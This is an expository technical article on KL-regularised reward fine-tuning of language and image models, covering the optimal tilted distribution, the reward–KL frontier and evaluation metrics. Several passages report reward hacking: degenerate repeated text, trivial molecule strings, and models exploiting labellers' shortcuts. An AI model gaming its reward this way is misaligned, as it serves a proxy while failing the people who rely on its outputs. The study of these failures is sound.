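# KL-regularised reward maximisation for generative models

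## Generative models, learned rewards and the penalty that joins them

KL-regularised reward maximisation is a way of training a generative model further after it has learned to imitate data. A generative model draws samples (texts, images, melodies, molecules) from a probability distribution. Its first training, on a large body of examples, brings that distribution close to the one the examples came from. The second stage adjusts the model to raise the average reward of its samples, where the reward is a number that scores each sample. The reward is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the developers care about, so they subtract from it a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before the second stage. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes from information theory and measures how far one probability distribution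 is from another.

Developers use the method to fit language models' answers to human judgements and to raise their scores on mathematics and code. They usually use it to make image generators follow prompts accurately and render legible text.

### How the two kinds of model produce a sample

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

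p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.01. Finding the exact likelihood of an existing text takes little compute, because one runs the network over it once and multiplies the token probabilities. The KL divergence, however, is an average over all possible texts, and even short texts are too numerous to enumerate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write 24-token continuations, of which more than 10¹¹² are possible. Even in this case, one can only estimate the KL divergence from samples.

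Image generators mostly work differently. In the flow-matching recipe that Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe, training mixes a real image x₀ with an equally large array of random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t increases, the mixture changes at the rate ε − x₀, its velocity. The network takes only x_t and t as input and is trained by least squares to predict that velocity. To generate an image, the sampler draws fresh noise at t = 1 and moves backwards along the predicted velocity in small steps until t = 0, evaluating the network again at each step.

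A diffusion model is similar, but its sampler also adds a little new noise at every step. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, describes it in continuous time. A forward process gradually turns data into noise, and a stochastic differential equation runs the process in reverse. The network learns to approximate the one unknown term in the reverse equation, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data (the "score").

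Neither sampler directly gives the probability density of the finished image. In a diffusion model, infinitely many noise paths can end at the same image, and its density is an integral over all of them. A deterministic flow does have a formula for the density, but evaluating it means tracking how the flow expands and contracts volume along the whole path, which takes too much computation to repeat for every training sample. Passaro and colleagues treat the log-likelihood as intractable. Existing methods replace it with either the probabilities of the individual sampling steps, which are easy to compute, or a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Computing the penalty for an image model therefore requires a quite different method from the one used for language models, where it can be calculated directly from the network's outputs.

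### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some rewards don't have to be learned. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) train language models on mathematics with a reward of 1 when the boxed final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. There is no such test for the quality of a summary, and people struggle to score it consistently. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that their scores shifted as the model's outputs changed. Asking labellers which output is better works more reliably.

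Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their reward this way. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The reward model was a copy of the summarising model with a new output layer that returns a single number r(x, y) for post x and summary y. Its training assumes that a labeller prefers y₀ to y₁ with probability

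σ(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that the labeller picks the higher-scored summary 88% of the time.

Only differences in reward enter that formula, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the result. Stiennon and colleagues set the constant by giving the human-written summaries a mean score of zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their rewards to unit variance on the original model's samples. Rescaling matters because the regularisation weight β trades reward against KL, so a β that suits one reward will not suit another with a different spread.

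On news articles, a kind of text absent from its preference data, the larger of the two reward models agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. This nearly matched the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, which was itself low at 66.9%. The model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary while making it shorter, the reward model ranked the edited version higher in only 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for a separate set of human evaluators. Training on this reward pushes towards longer summaries, and the trained models did write longer ones.

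### Reward on its own

A small bias like that one grows under optimisation. In a controlled test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward, so positive-sounding continuations scored well, and trained the language model with no penalty. The model produced the same string for three different story openings, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance that the text is positive, according to the classifier.

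In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in chemistry. They rewarded a model for writing valid, drug-like molecules in a text notation, and found that it could exploit the reward with the one-atom string "N" or with a long run of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…", which scores unrealistically high on one chemical property. They added rules to the reward to prevent this. In their music experiment, they trained a melody model only on rules of music theory and measured the damage by checking how probable its notes were under the original network, which had learned from real songs. The average probability was about 0.026, no better than choosing uniformly among the 38 available actions.

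In image models, the more common symptom is that pictures generated from different random seeds come to resemble each other. Learned rewards can also be over-optimised, meaning that the proxy reward keeps rising while human judges like the outputs less and less. Stiennon and colleagues optimised one summariser so heavily against their reward model that the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

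### KL divergence and the objective

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over samples from p, of how much more probability p assigns to the sample than q does, on a log scale. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

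Suppose a reference model answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a trained model gives each answer half the time. The reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's samples, is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats. The forward KL, averaged over the reference model's samples, is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. If the trained model instead always answers A, the reverse KL is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the trained model never produces B. Reward training almost always uses the reverse KL, which heavily penalises producing what the reference model hardly ever produces, but only lightly penalises no longer producing something the reference model produced occasionally.

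The objective is to find the distribution p that maximises

E_{x∼p}[r(x)] − β KL(p‖p_ref),

the average reward of the model's samples minus β times their departure from the reference model p_ref. Where there are prompts, both distributions are conditional on the prompt and the whole expression is averaged over prompts. Suppose that in the example above B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing.

| Trained model | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.2 |
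|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (90% A, 10% B) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.54 |

At β = 1, staying put beats both alternatives. At β = 0.2, always answering B comes out ahead of the other two. (The exact optimum lies at neither of the listed points. It is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r(x)/β).)

Training applies the penalty to each sample separately. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues replace the reward r(x) with r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)), so an output ten times as probable as it was under the reference model has its reward reduced by 2.3β. Tang writes α for β, and the Sequence Tutor objective divides the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty, which is equivalent when c = β.

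KL values in practice are much larger than those in the table. For their human-judged sentiment task, Ziegler's group adjusted β to hold the KL at 10 nats, so a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, and the continuations the group printed still read as ordinary fiction.

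Why this penalty and not some other? Splitting it in two helps:

−KL(p‖p_ref) = H(p) + E_{x∼p}[log p_ref(x)],

where H(p) = −E_{x∼p}[log p(x)] is the entropy of the model, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards samples that the reference model finds plausible. If the reference is uniform, so that every outcome has the same probability, the second term is a constant and only the entropy bonus survives. This special case is entropy regularisation, long familiar in reinforcement learning. (Tang, confusingly for a newcomer, uses "entropy-regularized fine-tuning" for the penalty towards a pretrained model as well.)

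The special case of a uniform reference, where the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus, is nearly useless for text. Ziegler's group ran the sentiment experiment again with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty and got more varied gibberish. A uniform reference gives incoherent text the same probability as prose, and there is far more incoherent text. Keeping log p_ref and dropping the entropy term has a different drawback. Jaques and colleagues point out that the optimum is then deterministic, with a single best choice at each step.

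Stiennon and colleagues include the KL penalty to keep the model exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and relevant to the opening.

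The KL penalty can keep a model's output close to natural language, but the goal has to come from the reward. One night a coding error in Ziegler's project flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would have produced incoherent text, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained to produce the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. The labelling instructions had demanded very low ratings for sexually explicit continuations. By the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing explicit text whatever the opening, and the penalty had kept that text fluent, as intended.

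### Close to the reference model, which is only close to the data

The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained model, and so only indirectly close to the training data. Tang distinguishes the data distribution, the pretrained model that approximates it, and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's distance from the data is at most the pretrained model's own error plus the distance added by fine-tuning. The KL penalty limits only the added distance, so no value of β reduces the pretrained model's error. In a diffusion model, that error comes from errors in the learned score, which accumulate over the sampling time, and from starting the sampler at a convenient noise distribution that only roughly matches the true end of the forward process.

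These errors can be large. In the melody network that Jaques and colleagues used as their reference, 63.3% of notes were part of an excessively repeated passage. Their molecule network produced valid molecules only 30.3% of the time. A model with KL = 0 reproduces both faults exactly, and a large β heavily penalises correcting them. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which ties the outputs to the pretrained model even more directly, preserves that model's biases along with its diversity.

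### Judging the result

A rise in the training reward does not show that training went well, because training directly optimises that reward. The simplest independent check is to score the outputs with a held-out reward model, which was not used in training. This check will miss any fault that the held-out model shares with the training reward, and two reward models trained on judgements from the same labellers may well both favour longer outputs. The held-out model also scores samples one at a time, so it can miss a lack of variety among them. Passaro and colleagues report scores from two such models for images, ImageReward and PickScore, but decline to use them as evidence about reward hacking, because a generator that returned nearly the same image for every seed could still score well on both.

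Human comparison measures how often judges prefer the model's output to some baseline. Stiennon and colleagues found that judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Summary length can confound such figures, and it explained about a third of the gap between their larger feedback-trained model and its supervised counterpart.

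Human judges also make systematic errors, and a model trained on their judgements can learn to exploit them. Labellers preferred summaries from the earlier models of Ziegler's group to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts, which the group called worrisome. The models were mostly copying whole sentences from the source, and the labellers had apparently been using copying as a quick test of accuracy. The paper calls it "perilous" to use the labellers who supplied the training data as the final judges. Stiennon's team responded by training labellers closely and checking their choices against the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

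For departure from the reference model, image researchers compare whole sets of samples. The Fréchet distance passes two sets of images through a feature network, takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set, and computes

‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^{1/2} Σ_p Σ_q^{1/2})^{1/2} ).

The Fréchet distance between two sets of images is usually called FID when the features come from the Inception network. It does not detect differences that leave the feature means and covariances unchanged, or differences that the features do not capture. FID traditionally compares generated images with real ones, but Passaro and colleagues compare each model's 64 images per prompt with 64 from the pretrained model. A low value then means only that the images changed little from the pretrained model's, which may have been poor. Useful reward training has to raise the value somewhat.

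Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) drops the restriction to means and covariances. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two samples are:

MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

with x, x′ drawn from p and y, y′ from q. For a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a few dozen samples, though, it picks up only the differences to which the kernel is sensitive, and a kernel built on plain numerical distance may pass over what a viewer would notice first.

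DreamSim diversity is computed from a single set of images. DreamSim is a perceptual distance fitted to human judgements of visual similarity, and the diversity score is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the DreamSim features of two independent samples. The score is zero if all the images are identical. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model, Passaro and colleagues measured 0.302 on one set of prompts before reward training and 0.163 after reward training with a weak KL penalty. The score does not measure quality, so a model that responded to a prompt with unrelated, low-quality images would still score high.

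For problems with checkable answers, the common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time, the first has the higher pass@1 (0.5 against 0.3). The second has the higher pass@16 (more than 0.99 against 0.5) because it has a chance of solving every problem. Pass@1 alone therefore cannot reveal a loss of variety, while lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Both measures check only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

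All these measures of departure and diversity tend to worsen during training, so comparing two methods after the same number of steps mostly shows which one trained faster. Passaro and colleagues instead evaluate each model at its first checkpoint that reaches a given reward.

### From control theory to language models and back

The objective predates all of these models. In 2007 Emanuel Todorov described a class of stochastic control problems in which the controller's cost is the divergence between the system's behaviour with and without control. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) recast these problems as minimising a KL divergence, so that finding the best control became a problem of probabilistic inference.

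Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to sequence models. The uncontrolled behaviour was that of a recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs, and the control changed the network so that its melodies followed the rules of music theory. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3% to almost zero. Listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher than the original network's, and the new notes were more probable under the original network than those of a model trained on reward alone.

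Their reward was still a handwritten list of rules. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the rules with a model of human choices, and replaced the small music network with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. Stiennon and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and collected their labels in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Shah and colleagues give an objective of the same form for training language models to reason, with a verifier in place of the preference model.

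In 2023, Ying Fan and colleagues, and Kevin Black and colleagues, began to fine-tune diffusion models with reinforcement learning, treating each denoising step as an action. The likelihood of a finished image is hard to compute, so Fan's group penalised the individual steps instead. These penalties add up to a KL divergence between whole sampling paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images. In 2024, Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues posed the fine-tuning of a diffusion model as a stochastic control problem in continuous time, close to Todorov and Kappen's formulation. Tang made their proposal rigorous.

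## The distribution the objective asks for

In the two-answer example, where the reference model gives A 90% of the time and only B earns a reward, the best possible model answers B 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.2. Both figures come from a formula that holds for any reference model and nearly any reward:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

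The factor exp(r(x)/β) gives high-reward outputs more weight, and the constant Z rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. At β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.9 while B's rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27. The weights now total 1.17, so B's probability is 0.27/1.17 ≈ 23%. Statisticians call p* a tilted distribution. For images and other continuous outputs, the sum becomes an integral. If the model takes prompts, each prompt has its own p* and Z.

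### Deriving the optimum

Write J(p) for the objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over samples from p, so they fit under one sum:

J(p) = Σₓ p(x) [ r(x) − β log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) ].

Take −β outside, and move the reward into the logarithm by writing r(x)/β as log exp(r(x)/β):

J(p) = −β Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / [p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)] ).

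By the definition of p*, the expression in square brackets equals Z p*(x):

J(p) = −β Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / [Z p*(x)] ).

Since Z is a constant and p sums to 1, log Z comes out of the sum:

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on p, so training can only change the second term. The divergence in that term, KL(p‖p*), is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore β log Z, which only p* attains, and every other model falls short by β KL(p‖p*). In the two-answer example at β = 0.2, the maximum is 0.55 and the unchanged reference model scored 0.10. Its divergence from p* is 2.26 nats, which multiplied by 0.2 gives the shortfall of 0.45.

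*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this result to information theory papers by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the proof above for an agent's whole trajectories.

Maximising regularised reward is thus the same problem as matching p*. (A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum.) *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradients also agree, up to the factor −β, so each exact gradient step on the objective is also a step towards p*. The KL divergence from p* measures how far the model is from the optimum and reaches zero there, while the KL penalty measures departure from p_ref and is usually still well above zero at that point.

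Z cancels when one compares two outputs x and y:

log( p*(x) / p*(y) ) = log( p_ref(x) / p_ref(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β.

If x and y have equal rewards, their relative probability under p* is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore preserves all the reference model's biases among equally rewarded outputs, including unwanted biases. An output with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under p*, however high its reward.

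### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for p* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and p* is the posterior.

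In some cases p* is literally a Bayesian posterior. Suppose r(x) is the log of the probability that a reader finds text x inoffensive. At β = 1, p* is then the distribution of the reference model's texts given that the reader found them inoffensive, and Z is the probability that the reader finds a random text from the reference model inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the reader's probability, as if two independent readers had both found the text inoffensive. A large β gives the evidence less weight, so a strong penalty means only a modest update of the prior, as described in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

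The literal version requires r(x) ≤ 0 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the reward has a finite maximum r_max, we can meet this condition by subtracting r_max from every reward, which changes Z but not p*.

The analogy with evidence is looser when the reward is learned from comparisons. A reward gap of 2 means that a labeller prefers the higher-scored output at odds of 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, p* multiplies the reference model's odds between the two outputs by the same 7.4. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 7.4¹⁰, or nearly 500 million, as though ten independent judgements had each favoured that output at 7.4 to 1. The labels do not support that much confidence. In practice developers choose β according to how strongly they want to favour high-reward outputs, and calling exp(r(x)/β) "evidence" does not justify their choice.

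The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Korbak and colleagues observe that, without it, a model maximises the objective by producing only the highest-scoring output, or outputs if several tie. This holds even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, so the problem is separate from errors in the reward. They concede that someone translating or summarising a document may want only the best output. Even then, a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and a language model's most probable output is often poor.

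They also use the reading to separate choosing the target distribution from approximating it. The target need not come from an exponentiated reward. For example, to stop a dialogue system from swearing, one can give every text with a curse word zero probability and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A model can then turn out badly because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it. They admit that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

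Dividing the identity by β gives J(p)/β = log Z − KL(p‖p*), so J(p)/β cannot exceed log Z, the log-probability of the evidence. This makes it an evidence lower bound. Adjusting p to raise this bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior too complicated to compute.

Samples from p* can also be drawn without training. Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025) restate the method for generative models with bounded rewards in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. The sampler draws an output x from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept outputs are exact samples from p*. As Tang notes, the average number of draws per kept sample is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is about nine for the two-answer example at β = 0.2. If the best output had a one-in-a-million probability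 under the reference model, the number would approach a million as β fell. Training is an attempt to do the computation once, in advance, so that each later sample takes a single draw.

### When there is no optimum

The proof divides by Z, so Z must be finite, a condition Tang states explicitly. Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit or there are finitely many possible outputs, as there are for any language model with a maximum output length.

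Suppose the reference distribution is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is x². For β of 2 or less, exp(x²/β) grows at least as fast as the normal density shrinks, so Z is infinite. A trained model N(0, v) earns an average reward of v, and its KL from the reference is (v − 1 − log v)/2. At β = 2 its objective is therefore 1 + log v, which increases without limit as v grows, so no model maximises it. For β above 2, Z is finite and p* is a normal distribution with variance β/(β − 2).

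*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) points out that real reward models usually end in a layer that can output any number, so their construction sets no upper limit on the reward. Z is still finite for text of limited length, but it can depend almost entirely on outputs so rare that nobody will ever sample them, which is a more realistic worry than an infinite Z.

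### A fixed KL budget

Instead of penalising KL, one can set a limit Δ on it and ask for the highest average reward within that limit. The two problems have the same solutions. Take the p* for some β, and let Δ be its KL from the reference model. Any other model p within the budget satisfies

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p_ref) ≤ E_{p*}[r] − βΔ,

because p* maximises the penalised objective. Rearranging,

E_p[r] ≤ E_{p*}[r] − β( Δ − KL(p‖p_ref) ) ≤ E_{p*}[r],

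since the bracket is not negative. No model within the budget beats p*. In the language of constrained optimisation, β is the Lagrange multiplier of the KL constraint, the price of one nat in units of reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, reach the same solution from the general conditions for a constrained optimum and show that it is unique.

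To convert a budget Δ into a penalty, one lowers β until the KL of p* reaches Δ. Ziegler and colleagues did roughly this when they adjusted β during training to hold the KL at 10 nats. Beyond a certain point, a larger budget no longer raises the expected reward. In the two-answer example, that point is 2.30 nats, the KL of a model that always answers B.

With many prompts, the optimal model depends on whether the KL budget applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately. Mroueh limits the average, which corresponds to the usual penalised objective with a single β for all prompts. Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt, which in effect gives each prompt its own β. With a single β, the optimal model departs a long way from the reference on prompts where the reference's outputs vary greatly in reward, and not at all where they all score the same. An average KL of 10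 nats can therefore include prompts on which the two models barely differ and others on which they differ greatly.

### The reward–KL frontier

Each β gives one p*, with its own average reward and its own KL. As β varies, these pairs trace the reward–KL frontier, the highest average reward attainable at each value of KL. Its shape follows from a short calculation. Let s = 1/β, and write R for the average reward under p* and K for KL(p*‖p_ref). Differentiating log Z with respect to s gives the average reward:

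d(log Z)/ds = Σₓ p_ref(x) r(x) exp(s r(x)) / Z = R.

Differentiating again gives

dR/ds = E_{p*}[r²] − (E_{p*}[r])² = Var_{p*}(r).

As β falls, the average reward under the optimal model p* rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under p*. Lowering β therefore brings further gains while the model's outputs still differ in reward, but almost none once they all score nearly the same.

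For the KL, the formula for p* gives log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) = s r(x) − log Z. Averaging this under p*,

K = sR − log Z, and so dK/ds = R + s Var_{p*}(r) − R = s Var_{p*}(r).

Dividing one rate by the other leaves

dR/dK = 1/s = β.

The slope of the frontier at p* is β. At the optimum for β = 0.1, one more nat of KL can raise the expected reward by slightly less than 0.1, because the slope falls as K grows. The slope is infinite at K = 0. For small K, R exceeds the reference model's average reward by about √(2 Var_ref(r) · K), where Var_ref(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference model, so the first gains in reward require very little KL.

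Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the gain. Average log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) first under p* and then under p_ref, subtract, and log Z drops out:

E_{p*}[r] − E_{p_ref}[r] = β [ KL(p*‖p_ref) + KL(p_ref‖p*) ].

The more useful part of their work is a method for estimating the frontier before training. It draws many outputs from the reference model, scores them, and weights each in proportion to exp(r(x)/β). The weighted average score estimates R, and the weights also give an estimate of K. Repeating the calculation on the same samples with different values of β traces the whole curve. The group used 10,000 samples per prompt and found that 1,000 were often enough.

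Reweighting n samples can never produce an estimated KL above log n, the value reached when all the weight is on a single sample. With 10,000 samples, the estimated curve therefore has to end by 9.2 nats, short of the 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues ran their sentiment task. The paper acknowledges that the estimates converge slowly when β is small.

### A Gaussian example

Let the reference distribution be N(0, 1) and the reward be r(x) = x, so that larger numbers score higher. The unnormalised weight of x under p* is then

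exp(−x²/2) · exp(x/β) = exp( −(x − 1/β)²/2 ) · exp( 1/(2β²) ),

by completing the square. The first factor on the right is the shape of a normal distribution centred on 1/β, so p* = N(1/β, 1), and the second is Z. The average reward is 1/β. The KL is K = sR − log Z = 1/β² − 1/(2β²) = 1/(2β²). Eliminating β gives the frontier:

average reward = √(2 · KL).

| β | Optimum p* | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Maximum objective | Reference samples that score above the new average |
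|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | N(2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | N(4, 1) | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.003% |

Halving β doubles the average reward and quadruples the KL. As the last column shows, at β = 0.25 the reference model would beat a typical output of the optimal model about once in 30,000 samples. The example agrees with all the earlier formulas. The variance of the reward under p* is always 1, so the average reward grows with 1/β at rate 1. As a function of the KL, K, the average reward is √(2K), and its slope is 1/√(2K) = β. The forward and reverse KL are both 1/(2β²), so β times their sum is 1/β, which matches Monteiro Paes and colleagues' expression.

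In this example, p* has the same spread as the reference distribution and differs only in its centre, because the reward is linear and the reference is normal. With the reward −x²/2, which favours values near zero, p* has variance β/(β + 1) and narrows to a point as β falls to zero.

Mroueh proves that the Gaussian curve is also an upper limit for a large class of rewards. Suppose the tails of the reward under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ² (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). Then the gain in average reward is at most √(2σ² · KL) for any model, however one trained it. The identity J(p) ≤ β log Z gives a quick proof. If one shifts the reward to have mean zero under the reference model, the assumption says that log Z ≤ σ²/(2β²), so

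E_p[r] ≤ β KL(p‖p_ref) + σ²/(2β)

for every β > 0. Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the bound.

Korbak and colleagues mention that Yuntao Bai's group found experimentally that reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL during preference training, and they say that the Bayesian account does not yet explain this. The Gaussian example offers a possible explanation, since we would expect this curve if the reference model's rewards were roughly normal. The explanation is only partial, because the curve describes optimal models and a training run passes through models that are not optimal. The exact formula given by Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the square-root law when rewards are normally distributed, so they go too far in presenting it as disproving the law. Their formula does show that the law is not universal, since, for instance, the average reward has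 to level off at 1 when each reward is either 0 or 1.

### Very large and very small β

As β → ∞, exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1 for every output, so p* approaches the reference model. The gain in average reward shrinks like Var_ref(r)/β, and the KL shrinks faster, like Var_ref(r)/(2β²).

As β → 0 with finitely many outputs, p* concentrates on those with the highest reward and keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. If two correct answers both earn the top reward and the reference model gives one of them nine times as often as the other, the limit keeps the nine-to-one ratio. The KL tends to −log P, where P is the reference model's total probability of producing a top-scoring output. At β = 0 exactly, however, every distribution over the top-scoring outputs is optimal, because the objective no longer favours the one closest to the reference model. In the Gaussian example the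 reward has no maximum, so p* has no limit and its centre moves off to infinity.

Tang explains collapse onto the reward by pointing to a bound on the distance from the training data, in which the term for fine-tuning grows without limit as β → 0. This explanation is weak because the bound concerns total variation, which never exceeds 1, and for rewards between 0 and r_max the term passes 1 once r_max/β exceeds 0.7. At smaller β, the bound gives no information about the model. The formula for p* is a better guide because it shows which outputs gain probability and by how much.

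### Why a trained network falls short

So far p could be any distribution. A network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues note that p* may not be one of them. In that case, training aims for the representable distribution with the smallest KL(p‖p*). GX-Chen and colleagues fit a single normal curve to a target with two peaks, and the curve covers one peak and misses the other. When they fit a flexible distribution to a two-peaked target in the same way, it recovers both peaks. Large networks are presumably closer to the flexible case, so when one covers only part of p*, limited capacity is not the first explanation to consider.

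Computing p* is hard even for a network that could represent it. To produce p* one token at a time, the network has to multiply the reference model's probability for each candidate token by the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text from there. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies a simplified language in which each token depends only on the one before it and the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs. One can compute these averages exactly in that language by working backwards from the last token. In a real language model, every token depends on all the earlier ones, and the network has to learn the averages from samples.

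Samples from the reference model may not include the outputs that p* favours. Suppose the reference model produces the correct answer once in a million attempts, and that this answer earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the answer's weight by e²⁰, so p* gives the correct answer 99.8% of the time. Yet 100,000 samples from the reference model have less than a 10% chance of containing it even once. Until it appears, all the observed rewards are equal and give training no direction towards the answer. Training may therefore never leave its starting point, even though the optimum is a nearly perfect model.

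Training can miss rare bad outputs for the same reason. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, rewarding it for completions that a classifier judged non-toxic. The outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model had almost stopped producing the outputs that training needed to penalise. A method that deliberately searched for bad completions reduced their probability much further. The average reward was nearly the same for both methods, so it did not show that standard training had stalled.

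Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the overall shortfall by comparing trained models with the frontier they had estimated. They tested two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model and on safety with a seven-billion-parameter one. Even after an extensive search over settings, both algorithms stayed well below the frontier at every KL they reached. A much cruder method, best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier throughout. Performance near the frontier was therefore attainable on these tasks, though it required N draws for every answer. The researchers suspect a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods, but two tasks and two fairly small models are limited evidence for that conclusion.

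Image generators show a similar gap between the target and what training produces. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that turn noise into an image in one to four steps. Fine-tuning the generator directly with a GRPO variant raised the training reward in the four-step case, but the images matched their prompts less well and became less varied. The researchers then froze the generator and trained a second network to choose its input noise. If that network learns the right tilted distribution over noise, the generator's outputs follow p* exactly. The second method balanced reward and quality better, which suggests that much of the damage came from how the first method trained the generator and not from the tilted target.

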